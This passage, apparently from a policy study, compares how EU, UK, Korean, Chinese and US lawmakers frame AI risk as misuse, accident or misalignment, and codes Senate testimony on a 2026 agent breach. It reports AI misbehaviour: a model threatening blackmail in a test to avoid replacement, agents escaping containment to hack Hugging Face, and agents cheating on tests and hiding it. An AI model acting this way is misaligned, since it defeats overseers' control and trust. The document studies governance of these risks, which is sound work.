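| Sanders and Casar's superintelligence ban | Announced in September 2026 | – | – | Central | Developers | Development |
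| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July 2026, since revised | Central | – | Central | Developers, in tiers by size | Internal use to after release |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in December 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Central | Developers | Before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Unclear | Partly | Central | Developers | Development to after release |

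## How other legislatures frame the same risks

The evidence so far comes from the United States, where lawmakers may frame AI risk as they do because of the legal tools they have. A legislature that mostly writes product regulations might treat a harm as an accident, while one that relies on criminal law might treat the same harm as a crime. The European Union, the United Kingdom, South Korea and China have different legal traditions, so comparing them is a rough test of this explanation. Legal tradition seems to strongly affect who bears a duty and when it applies, and to have less effect on which dangers lawmakers name.

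### The European Union

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a product-safety law. Makers of lifts, toys and medical devices already had to assess their products and mark them as compliant before selling them in the EU, and the Commission extended this procedure to AI. It sorted AI systems by intended use. The provider of a system for screening job applicants or managing a power grid would have to test it, document it and make sure a person could stop it, while the provider of a spam filter would have almost no duties. The proposal mainly framed AI risk as a risk of accidents, though it also banned a few deliberate practices, such as social scoring by governments.

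The EU has broad authority over its single market, including the power to regulate products, but much less over criminal law, which member states mostly write themselves. As venue theory would predict, it treated AI as a product.

General-purpose models did not fit this scheme, because a model that drafts contracts, debugs software and answers questions about chemistry has no single intended use. The Council, which represents the member states, added general-purpose systems to its version in December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The European Parliament added separate duties for "foundation models" in June 2023. France, Germany and Italy then argued for self-regulation, but in the final negotiations that December the Parliament and Council agreed on a stricter tier for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if a developer trained the model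 with more than 10²⁵ computing operations (Schwab, Naidoo et al., *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 2026), a tenth of the usual American threshold.

Recital 110 gives the fullest account of what the legislators meant by systemic risk, and it includes all three framings, although the law began with only one. A recital is part of a law's preamble, which explains the law's purpose without creating duties. This one lists major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves or train other models. It also mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

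The phrase about alignment matches earlier wording in the Bletchley Declaration, which the United States, China and 27 other signatories agreed to at a British summit in November 2023. The EU's final negotiations took place a month later. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes the declaration's wording.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 is more specific. Independent experts drafted it for the Commission, and Yoshua Bengio chaired one of their working groups. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must always assess four risks:

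- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, mainly that a model makes an attack easier;
- loss of control;
- cyber offence, in which a model enables sophisticated attacks on computer systems;
- harmful manipulation, in which a model helps to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

Three of the four systemic risks the Code specifies are mostly about misuse, and the fourth, loss of control, is about misalignment. Signatories must also consider other systemic risks, including major accidents, but ordinary unreliability is not one of the four. The Code has one of the looser definitions of loss of control, since it does not require the loss to be irreversible, as Stix and colleagues point out.

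By December 2026, the different parts of the EU's rules had very different legal force.

| Part of the EU's rules | Main danger | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses | Deliberate practices, such as social scoring | Binding since February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk | All three framings | Binding since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
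| Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Misuse and misalignment | Voluntary; applies to companies that sign |
| Duties for high-risk systems | Accidents and discrimination | Postponed to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

The postponement is part of the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments. It applies to the product-safety rules that the Commission started with, while the newer rules for general-purpose models kept their timetable. The main reason was that the technical standards companies would need in order to comply were not ready, so the delay does not show that the EU now cares less about accidents.

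The binding duties for general-purpose models are much less specific than the Code. Article 55 of the Act requires developers to assess systemic risks, test their models adversarially and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". Only the Code lists the four risks, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. According to Schwab and colleagues, the Digital Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity. If a company that had not signed the Code ignored loss of control, the AI Office would have to argue that Article 55 already covers that risk.

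### The United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. The government told Lord Goldsmith in September 2026 that existing regulators deal with most AI systems at the point of use, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This works fairly well for accidents, since a medicines regulator can judge whether a diagnostic tool is safe, but badly for misalignment, because a model can escape from its developer before anyone uses it.

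Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. The government had still not introduced them by October 2026, as Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing. Instead, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly on harm from illegal AI-generated content, which is mainly a misuse framing. Ministers had not used this power by October 2026 either.

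Members of both houses have been more willing to discuss misalignment than these laws might suggest. In December 2025 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied to a question about superintelligence that "the possibility of their development must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). A week later MPs discussed AI safety in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where they cannot vote on the topic (Hansard, 2025). In January 2026 the House of Lords debated a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, that autonomous AI systems might "evade human oversight and control" (Hansard, 2026).

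Three weeks after that, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked the government to seek an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. According to Hansard (2026), he named biological weapons first and then loss of control. Lord Strasburger gave a more theoretical account of how an AI system might learn that resources and protection from shutdown help it achieve its goals. He defined misaligned systems as ones "whose goals have been changed" so that they no longer match humanity's interests. Under the usual definition, a system can be misaligned without anyone having changed its goals. His version is easier to fit into a causal story because it suggests that someone or something changed them.

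The speakers disagreed more about the remedy than about the danger. Baroness Neville-Jones called control "the key issue" and thought a moratorium highly desirable, but not achievable soon with Donald Trump as president. Lord Tarassenko thought a moratorium would be unenforceable and preferred a consultation on whether to give the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, a legal right to examine them. Lord Stevenson hoped that the government had no plan to suppress superintelligence. The minister answered that the UK would protect itself best by becoming a leader in developing and deploying AI, as Hersey (2026) reports in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*.

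Hunt offered a precedent for acting early. In the 1980s, when scientists could keep human embryos alive for only two days, the Warnock committee proposed a 14-day limit on experiments with them. A legislature can evidently regulate a danger before it materialises. But the committee could state its limit as a number of days, and nobody has an equally simple measure of superintelligence.

These debates were about six months before the Hugging Face breach, so they count somewhat against the prediction that misalignment gets little attention until a focusing event. But a short debate in the Lords commits nobody to anything, and these debates were partly the work of a policy entrepreneur. Hunt thanked the campaign group ControlAI for its support, and that September the group published a letter from more than 70 MPs and peers asking for a ban on superintelligence.

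The breach changed what members asked for. The Commons science committee wrote to Narayan about the escaped agents on 4 September (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Four days later the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives backbenchers up to ten minutes to argue for legislation they want. His bill would outlaw building, deploying or running a superintelligent AI system. The letter's signatories included 15 former ministers, but the government refused to support the bill (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). In October the Welsh MP Ben Lake planned to use another Commons debate to call for binding restrictions (Mansfield, *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, 2026).

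Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) six days after he introduced his bill. The report concentrates on discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy. Its examples include sexual deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners, and software that flags workers for discipline without good reason. The committee calls for an AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses of AI. Sobel thus led two proposals in the same week that describe the danger very differently. The committee's remit probably explains most of the difference, though its inquiry also began a year before the breach.

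The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee came closer to Sobel's bill in *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026). The report identifies ten gaps in British rules on frontier AI, including weak controls on internal deployment and containment, no mandatory incident reporting, and no power to halt a model. The committee, which can only make recommendations, proposes a legal duty on developers to prevent harm and a criminal offence of misusing models for harm. It names misuse, loss of control and cyberattacks together.

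### The renamed safety institutes

In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers emphasised weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child abuse, and announced a team to study criminal misuse. In June the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with an emphasis on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Canada later replaced "safety" in its institute's name with "measurement, evaluation and science". The British and American changes were executive decisions made without a legislative vote, and both moved the public emphasis towards misuse.

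The work changed less than the names. In January 2026 a minister told the Lords that the British institute's assessment of emerging risks would include pathways to superintelligence (Hansard, 2026). In July the institute reported 19 cases, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. A security institute can treat a misaligned agent much like an intruder, so the new vocabulary does not exclude work on misalignment. It may still affect what legislators think the institute is for.

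### South Korea and China

South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect in January 2026. South Korea and the EU are the only jurisdictions in the study by Schwab and colleagues that have written binding duties for developers of general-purpose models. The Korean law's stricter duties apply above a computing threshold, which the Assembly left to the government to set by decree.

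The risks the Act covers include those to critical infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and financial stability. Schwab and colleagues find that it names neither weapons nor loss of control, although a computing threshold normally suggests concern about the most capable models. Korean legislators seem to have combined the trigger of a frontier-model law with the concerns of ordinary regulation. The general duty to manage risk might require a developer to act if its model resisted shutdown, but an inspector working from the Act would have no particular reason to ask about it. The researchers were not fluent in Korean and relied partly on AI-assisted translation, so a Korean lawyer might read some provisions differently.

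Chinese official texts discuss misalignment, but the legislature did not write them. Wasil and Durgin quote a 2024 security standard for generative AI from the country's main committee on cybersecurity standards. Under the standard, companies should be cautious about models that can deceive humans, replicate themselves or modify themselves. Its rules about users are far more precise, and require a company to suspend anyone who enters illegal or "unhealthy" content three times in a row or five times in a day. Some of the content that the standard treats as a danger is political, such as calls to overthrow the socialist system, so misuse here includes speech that would be lawful in most democracies.

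The same committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and expanded its treatment of loss of control in a second version a year later. The framework guides companies and officials but is not a statute. Wasil and Durgin searched specifically for statements that acknowledge extreme risks, so their collection shows that Chinese experts and officials are aware of these risks but doesn't measure how often they mention them.

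China's National People's Congress has decided much less. In October 2025 its Standing Committee added a general article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, which supports research and calls for ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety oversight. The article is not framed specifically around misuse, accident or misalignment. China's cabinet had planned to submit a comprehensive AI law in 2023 and again in 2024, but dropped it from its legislative plan in 2025, and the congress had not passed one by the end of that year. Legal scholars have published drafts, which have no official standing.

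### Twenty jurisdictions compared

Schwab and colleagues studied what they call AI middle powers, which host no frontier developer. Their sample consists of 19 national jurisdictions, including the UK, South Korea, Brazil, India and Kenya, plus the EU itself. In June and July 2026, five researchers searched official sources for rules on general-purpose AI. They found 101 relevant documents, from statutes to strategy papers, and 382 provisions in four areas:

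- assessment of systemic risks;
- evaluation and verification of models;
- prohibitions, with the monitoring needed to detect breaches;
- reporting of serious incidents.

If a completed search found nothing in one of these areas, they recorded the absence as a result.

A document normally qualified only if it defined general-purpose AI or dealt with risks specific to it. The researchers also included documents about AI in general that had a provision on loss of control or on AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They argue that both dangers come from advanced general capabilities, which narrow systems do not have. The study therefore treats one misalignment risk and one misuse risk as equal grounds for including a document.

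Only the EU has binding law on AI in all four areas. Across the sample, 22% of provisions are in binding law. Japan and Kenya cover every area without any binding law, and South Africa covers none of the areas. Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that the EU's lead partly reflects their method, because they based their categories in part on the AI Act. But this cannot explain why so few provisions elsewhere are binding.

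Among the provisions on risk assessment, 11 name loss of control and 11 name the four kinds of weapons, compared with 21 for cyber risks and 21 for fundamental rights. The tie between loss of control and weapons is surprising because misuse was far more common than misalignment in the American count. It may mean less than it seems, because the study excludes defence and national security law, where many governments would put rules on weapons. All five loss-of-control provisions that apply before a model's release come from the EU.

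The prohibitions fit the American pattern better. Of the 127 prohibitions, 90 target a use of AI, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. A ban on a use applies to the person using the AI, so it works for misuse but hardly for an agent that nobody told to do harm. About half of the bans on uses are legally binding, compared with a fifth of the bans on capabilities. Only one prohibition covers weapons. More cover loss of control, but nearly three quarters of those are in documents from the United Arab Emirates, largely ethics guidance for developers against letting AI autonomously hurt or deceive people.

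Prohibitions are most common where a country already had suitable law, such as criminal law or online safety rules, and rarest where it did not. Of the 144 public bodies with some role in governing AI, 113 existed before they took on that role. These findings are the study's best evidence on legal tradition, and they support the prediction that attention goes to harms that fit existing committees and laws.

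Existing reporting rules can also limit which AI incidents a government learns about. Several countries route AI incidents through reporting systems for data breaches, cyberattacks or financial crime. If an AI agent escaped without exposing personal data, interrupting a service or making a suspicious payment, the escape might not trigger any of them. Israel's money-laundering authority adapted its system to AI by telling firms to report suspicions that involve deepfakes or generative AI, but this change mostly concerns people who use AI to deceive.

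### Tradition or imitation?

There are too few cases to separate the effect of legal tradition from the other differences between countries. The United States and China host the leading developers, while most other governments have to regulate models that foreign companies build. A British government with a majority can usually stop a backbencher's bill, so proposing a ban on superintelligence is fairly safe for an MP. The EU cannot legislate on national security as its members can, which may push it towards market rules whatever its lawmakers fear most.

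Countries also copy one another, so twenty jurisdictions are not twenty independent observations. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. France and Germany appear in the study separately from the EU, although their binding rules on general-purpose AI all come from it. An expert on Chile told Schwab and colleagues that the government's revised AI bill closely follows the AI Act. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes how the proposals in London and Washington to ban superintelligence came within about a week of each other.

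The EU's Code and California's SB 53 appeared less than three months apart, and both cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. They did so even though the Code grew out of product-safety law and SB 53 out of a failed liability bill. This overlap is easier to explain if lawmakers' advisers read the same research than if legal tradition decides which dangers lawmakers see. To separate the two influences, a researcher would need drafting records that show which foreign laws and expert reports the drafters used.

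## What witnesses and legislators say in hearings

Committees usually question experts in public, while drafting records are mostly private. Since 2023, witnesses before the US Congress have described misuse, accident and misalignment, sometimes all three in one statement. Legislators have often turned the conversation to competition with China or to who should pay for damage.

### How a committee frames a problem

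The chair of a committee or subcommittee, who belongs to the majority party, chooses a hearing's title and most of its witnesses. The minority party often chooses only one. In one recent House hearing, the witnesses were the president of a consumer technology trade group, the chief economist of a think tank, and Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, whom the House lists as the minority witness. A witness list is therefore better evidence of what the chair wanted to hear than of what experts generally believe.

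A hearing's title can affect the questions members ask. In June 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing called *Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead* (2025). According to the official transcript, Representative Darin LaHood read the title aloud before asking about a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. He acknowledged that some people saw those laws as consumer protection, but he wanted to know how the moratorium would affect America's chances of winning. That May, the Senate commerce committee had held a hearing called *Winning the AI Race* (2025). At a hearing with that title, a witness who thinks the race itself is the danger has to explain why the stated goal is a problem.

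A committee's jurisdiction also affects what witnesses discuss. Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher and former OpenAI board member, testified in 2024 at a Senate hearing on insiders' views of AI companies. When she later appeared before a House subcommittee on intellectual property, she said she would focus on trade secrets and competition, as CSET's *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary* shows. Her research also covers AI safety, but that was outside the subcommittee's remit.

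In 2023, the Senate held a separate event on misalignment, outside the committee system. It was part of a series of AI forums run by Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, and was called "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". A party leader apparently had to organize it because the problem belonged to no particular committee. In *Written statement*, Bourgon (2023), who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thanked the senators for a chance to discuss machines smarter than humans, a subject the institute had studied since 2000.

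### The Senate hearings of 2023

The Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law began a series of hearings on AI in May 2023. Richard Blumenthal chaired it, and Josh Hawley was the senior Republican. The first three witnesses were Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist; and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer.

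Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which he thought "could happen a lot of different ways". That fear fits any framing, but his examples were more specific. He worried about personalised disinformation, which is misuse, and proposed testing whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet, which is closer to loss of control. He wanted a government agency to license the most powerful models.

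Blumenthal quoted an old warning by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Marcus later said he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear. Even Blumenthal, one of the senators most interested in AI, replaced an unfamiliar danger with one that Congress had discussed for decades.

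Marcus mostly used the accident framing. He emphasised that the models were unreliable and made things up, and he wanted a safety review before release like the one for new drugs. He also warned that people would use them to manipulate elections.

Montgomery argued for what IBM called precision regulation, which meant writing rules for particular uses of AI and "not regulating the technology itself". A reasonable argument for this is that the same model may be harmless when it drafts emails and dangerous when it decides which patients to treat first, and that a health regulator knows more about patients than a new AI agency would. Such rules would also not apply to small developers whose models are never used in hospitals.

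IBM's approach favours the accident framing because it focuses on the dangers of systems in use. It can also address some misuse, since a legislature can ban a harmful use. But it does little about misalignment that appears during training or testing, before a model has customers. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were still being evaluated. Regulating uses also puts much of the burden on businesses that deploy models, which benefits companies that only develop them, though IBM does both. Gavin Newsom used similar reasoning when he complained that California's Senate Bill 1047 ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

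The next hearing, in July 2023, had three witnesses who knew the misalignment argument well: Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2023). Amodei, by then the chief executive of Anthropic, said that bias, privacy and misinformation were already problems, that misuse of AI for dangerous science would come within a few years, and that autonomous systems might threaten humanity in the longer term. He concentrated on misuse, and warned that AI could enable large-scale biological attacks by 2025 or 2026.

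Deborah Stone's theory suggests that misuse gets attention because it has a culprit, but Amodei focused on it because he thought it was a severe, near-term risk. He took misalignment seriously too. A witness with five minutes to speak may reasonably start with the nearer danger, and if many witnesses do this, legislators will hear more about misuse than misalignment.

Bengio said the risk depends on who has access to powerful systems, whether the systems act as intended, how capable they are, and how much they can do in the world. Limits on access mainly address misuse, and whether systems act as intended is a question of misalignment. Russell asked how people could keep power over machines more powerful than themselves. His proposed rules included a mandatory kill switch for systems that copy themselves or break into other computers.

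That was exactly three years before the Hugging Face breach, so at least some senators had heard a fairly full account of misalignment, including a remedy, long before it became news. Hung and colleagues found that few federal documents mentioned the problem by January 2026. Most members of Congress were not on the subcommittee, but ignorance cannot be the whole explanation.

### Three beliefs that senators and industry shared

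Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed these two hearings and the next four in the series, which ended in 2024. Those four dealt with legislation, journalism, election deepfakes and the views of AI insiders. The six hearings contain about 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented. She then looked for recurring themes, marking passages of one to six lines, and wrote notes on the understandings of AI that the speakers shared.

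Her figures for the witnesses are inconsistent. She writes that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen participants, but also that 21 people testified, and her list has 21 names. She lists eight as tech industry alone, three as tech industry combined with something else, and two as formerly of the industry. Industry's share is therefore 38%, 52% or 62%, depending on which of these groups are included. The two larger figures count Marcus as industry, although he is one of the industry's better-known critics. Her description of the witnesses as "overwhelmingly" from industry seems too strong, but companies were well represented.

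Leach identifies three beliefs that industry witnesses put forward and senators took up:

- AI will bring enormous benefits. Altman hoped that future tools would help to cure cancer but said that current ones could not. When Blumenthal listed cancer among AI's productive uses, he left out that qualification. Russell, who was there to warn about AI, valued success at $14 quadrillion or more.
- AI is inevitable. William Dally, the chief scientist of the chip company Nvidia, said that the genie was "already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same metaphor. Blumenthal said he did not expect a pause in development to happen, although Bengio and Russell had both signed a letter calling for one.
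- American AI serves American values, a belief that Leach calls AI nationalism. Rijul Gupta, the head of a company that detects deepfakes, warned against copying China's state-driven regulation. Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party.

Leach did not code the testimony for misuse, accident or misalignment, so her study cannot show how common each framing was. But the beliefs she describes would affect the three framings differently. If nobody can slow or redirect the development of AI, the remaining remedies apply when people buy and use it, and these work better for misuse and accidents than for misalignment. AI nationalism also fits the misuse framing, since a foreign government can misuse AI just as a criminal can.

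The study is limited as evidence of what senators believe, because Leach was looking for understandings that industry had shaped and gives representative quotations rather than counts. She argues that the belief in inevitability left Altman and Blumenthal unwilling to consider regulation that would slow development or limit companies' power. This is hard to reconcile with Altman's proposal for licences in the first hearing. Blumenthal and Hawley published a licensing framework that September and introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. Blumenthal may have thought that a general pause was politically hopeless and still wanted strict rules.

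### The race with China in 2025

*A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* contrasts Altman's positions on licensing at his 2023 and May 2025 appearances. In 2023 he wanted an agency that could take away a developer's licence, but in 2025 he said that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". He may have changed his mind on the merits, but Republicans had also won the White House and the Senate, and the second hearing was about winning the AI race. The senators' interest had shifted from mostly how to control AI to how to build more of it.

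The House hearing that June, whose title LaHood read out, was mostly about China, as intended. The chair, John Moolenaar, spoke of a new Cold War and of protecting American technology from "authoritarian misuse". But the senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, used all three framings in his opening statement. He described a therapy chatbot that encouraged a teenager to get rid of his parents, which is an accident in the sense used here, and AI that helps the Chinese police find and arrest Uyghurs, which is misuse. Then he played a clip from *The Matrix* and spoke of a rogue AI army that had escaped human control, which is misalignment.

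Krishnamoorthi immediately returned to the subject of China, which he said was trying to dominate AGI, "which will inevitably seek to surveil and suppress us". It is hard to tell whether he feared AGI itself or the government that owned it, so a careful coder would have to record both fears. He was clearer about the remedy, a bill that would require AGI to be aligned with human values, and he wanted no American or Chinese AI released until it was known to be safe.

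Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, told the committee that people can misuse AI systems and that the systems can also do things their creators did not intend. As an example of unintended behavior, he described a test in which Claude Opus 4 played an assistant at a fictional company. The model had access to emails implying that the company would soon replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. In some runs, it threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive kept it running.

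Clark introduced this example under "accident risks". Most researchers would now call it misalignment, since the model's problem was not a lack of skill. His wording follows the older usage of a 2016 paper on accidents that Amodei, his co-founder at Anthropic, co-wrote. As a result, anyone who searched the transcript for "misalignment" would miss the hearing's best-known example of it, while a search for "accident" would group it with car crashes.

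He then tied both dangers to the subject of the hearing, saying of the blackmail problem, "We can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China." He recommended tighter controls on exports of advanced chips first, then more federal capacity to test models. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who lobbies on AI policy, made a similar connection. He described a commercial race between two countries and a second race towards superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time". Beall asked Congress for a classified programme to measure the risks of both weaponisation and loss of control, and promised in the same testimony that America would outcompete Beijing.

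The third witness, the defence strategist Thomas Mahnken, thought the United States could fail if its fears slowed it down. When a member raised the trade-off between safety and speed, Clark answered that airbags and seat belts had helped sell cars. The comparison suits accidents, because customers will pay for a product that doesn't hurt them, but they have less reason to pay for tests of whether a model would deceive its developer.

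Some of the other members had clearly read about misalignment. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about the blackmail test and about research on models with hidden behaviours. When Clark tried to reassure him, he replied, "I'm not sure I feel a lot better." Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, called artificial superintelligence one of the largest existential threats, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the blogger thezvi thought this was unusually serious talk for Congress, but that most of the hearing was still rhetoric about beating China. The witnesses may have found it easier to get members to listen to concerns about misalignment by presenting it as part of the competition with China.

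### Economic engine and existential threat in 2026

On 3 March 2026 a Senate subcommittee held a hearing called "Less Hype, More Help: AI That Improves Safety, Productivity, and Care". The title presents safety as a benefit of AI, with no suggestion that AI itself might be unsafe. Mark Muro, who studies regional economies at Brookings, was a natural choice of witness for a subcommittee responsible for science, manufacturing and competitiveness. In *Written statement* (Muro, 2026), he thanked the senators for the chance to discuss how to "maximize and sustain the value for human flourishing" of America's AI sector.

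Six weeks later, a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes members taking turns to say what worried them. James Walkinshaw feared that federal workers were putting sensitive data into chatbots. William Timmons asked about pornographic images that use someone's likeness. Min, a California Democrat, feared "a revolution on our hands" if Congress did not prepare for AI's effects on ordinary people. Eric Burlison was more cheerful and asked how congressional districts could attract AI companies.

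John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that an AI system might refuse to let American forces take lethal action because it had concluded that this was immoral. To the commander, the system would be pursuing a goal that its user never gave it. But the developer may have trained it to refuse, in which case it would be working as intended. The example fits the definition of misalignment only if neither the commander nor the developer wanted the refusal.

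Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the panel whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, said he did not think AI would kill us, but the government should seriously fund AI safety research. Beall, who was also on the panel, warned that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress ignored national security concerns.

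The difference in mood between the March hearing and the April roundtable probably has several causes. Members can talk more freely at a roundtable than at a formal hearing, and the subcommittees had different responsibilities. Anthropic had also just restricted access to its Mythos model because of the model's ability to hack, and many members brought this up. Fear of AI on Capitol Hill predates the Hugging Face breach, which happened three months after the roundtable.

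Later hearings did not all become more fearful. In June the House subcommittee on cybersecurity examined frontier models, and its chair, Andy Ogles, warned that Chinese models could become "the default foundation of the global digital economy", according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Subcommittee Chairman Ogles Opens Hearing on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He also pointed out that AI was writing software faster than people could review it, which is an accident risk. The headline of the majority's summary, the House Homeland Security Committee's *ICYMI* (2026), was about the need for American leadership.

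After the breach, hearings covered misalignment as well as the earlier subjects. At a hearing about a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Senator Maria Cantwell covered misalignment, misuse and competition in a few sentences. She spoke of a model that "broke out of the sandbox", then of AI that can design biological weapons, and added, "But we still need to compete," according to a transcript from the Senate Commerce Committee (2026).

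These hearings are selected cases, mostly ones that attracted attention because someone famous testified or said something striking, so the apparent shift from oversight in 2023 to competition in 2025 and alarm in 2026 may not reflect a broader trend. Congress held many other hearings on AI, and a dull one on fraud or government software would be easy to overlook. Control of the Senate also changed halfway through this period. To establish a trend, researchers would have to code every AI hearing over several years with the same rules.

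### Coding the "Rogue AI" hearing

The Senate hearing of 30 September 2026 shows how hard it would be to write such rules. The full title of the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) is "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". The first two words suggest misalignment, while the rest could be the title of a hearing on terrorism. Hawley chaired the hearing and had invited Altman, who declined. Five other people testified.

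A coder could classify each witness's main framing by the cause of harm that takes up most of the testimony, and note a second framing where another cause is important to the argument.

Chris Painter is the president of Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI models and investigated the hack. His written testimony, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), stressed that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Painter described agents that cheated on their tests and tried to hide it. He said the hack was "just an offshoot" of a "much more ambitious goal". This is misalignment, because OpenAI had not given the agents that goal.

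However, a coder could accept every fact in Painter's account and still blame something else. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, considers the story of machines going rogue a distraction from the real problem, according to PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026). A coder who thinks OpenAI simply ran a badly contained test would code the event as an accident. The solution is to code the cause Painter gave, whether or not the coder agrees with him.

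Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, is the easiest witness to classify because his proposals address misalignment. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, Hobbhahn (2026) writes that scheming by AI models is no longer a thought experiment. He asked Congress to require "embedded evaluations", in which independent researchers with the same access as employees test models throughout development. He also wanted companies to preserve models' written reasoning in a form that people can read. Both measures apply before anyone outside the company uses the model.

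Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, also focused mainly on misalignment. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told senators that current AI systems do not always stick to their assigned goals and sometimes conceal this. He expected such behaviour to become harder to notice because models increasingly recognise tests and are getting harder to monitor and better at hacking. But he gave a structural reason why companies would take the risk, which was that Anthropic and OpenAI are racing to automate AI research. He said each company uses about half of its computing power for research and development, and suggested cutting that share to, for example, 10%, which would slow the race without fixing any particular model.

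Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, described a case of misuse in which an attacker used AI against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The AI system pointed the attacker to the network that runs the utility's equipment and quickly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette said AI was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry" but not necessarily inventing new kinds of attack. He wanted better sharing of threat information and a clearer federal contact for utilities under attack.

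Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, is the hardest witness to classify. He discussed who should be responsible for an agent's actions when nobody intended the harm, as is often the case with AI. He had in mind an autonomous agent that hacks without instructions, which suggests misalignment, but his remedies came from negligence and product liability law, which suggests an accident. He also proposed letting victims sue the companies that deploy agents, so his concern extended beyond developers.

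| Witness | Cause of harm | Main remedies | Main framing | Second framing or doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painter | Agents that cheated and hid it | Better information about incidents | Misalignment | Accident, if the cause is weak containment |
| Hobbhahn | Models that scheme | Independent testing during development; monitoring | Misalignment | None |
| Kokotajlo | Hidden goals in increasingly automated research | Transparency; less computing power for AI research | Misalignment | Structural risk |
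| Gaudette | Attackers who use AI | Shared threat information; support for utilities | Misuse | Accident, where utilities have weak defences |
| Ohm | Harm by agents that nobody intended | Clearer and stricter liability | Doubtful | Misalignment by cause, accident by remedy |

By this coding, three of the five witnesses mainly used the misalignment framing and one used the misuse framing. If a coder had to give each witness a single framing, the number under misalignment could range from one (Hobbhahn) to four, depending on whether the coder resolved every doubt against misalignment or in its favour. With a range that large, a count of hearings could easily depend more on the coding rules than on what the witnesses said. Recording causes and remedies separately would help, since Ohm's testimony is hard to classify only when they share one column.

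Even perfectly coded testimony would not show that most experts in 2026 worried about misalignment, because committee chairs choose the witnesses. A chair who wanted a hearing on cybercrime could have found five people like Gaudette to testify.

### Liability and China

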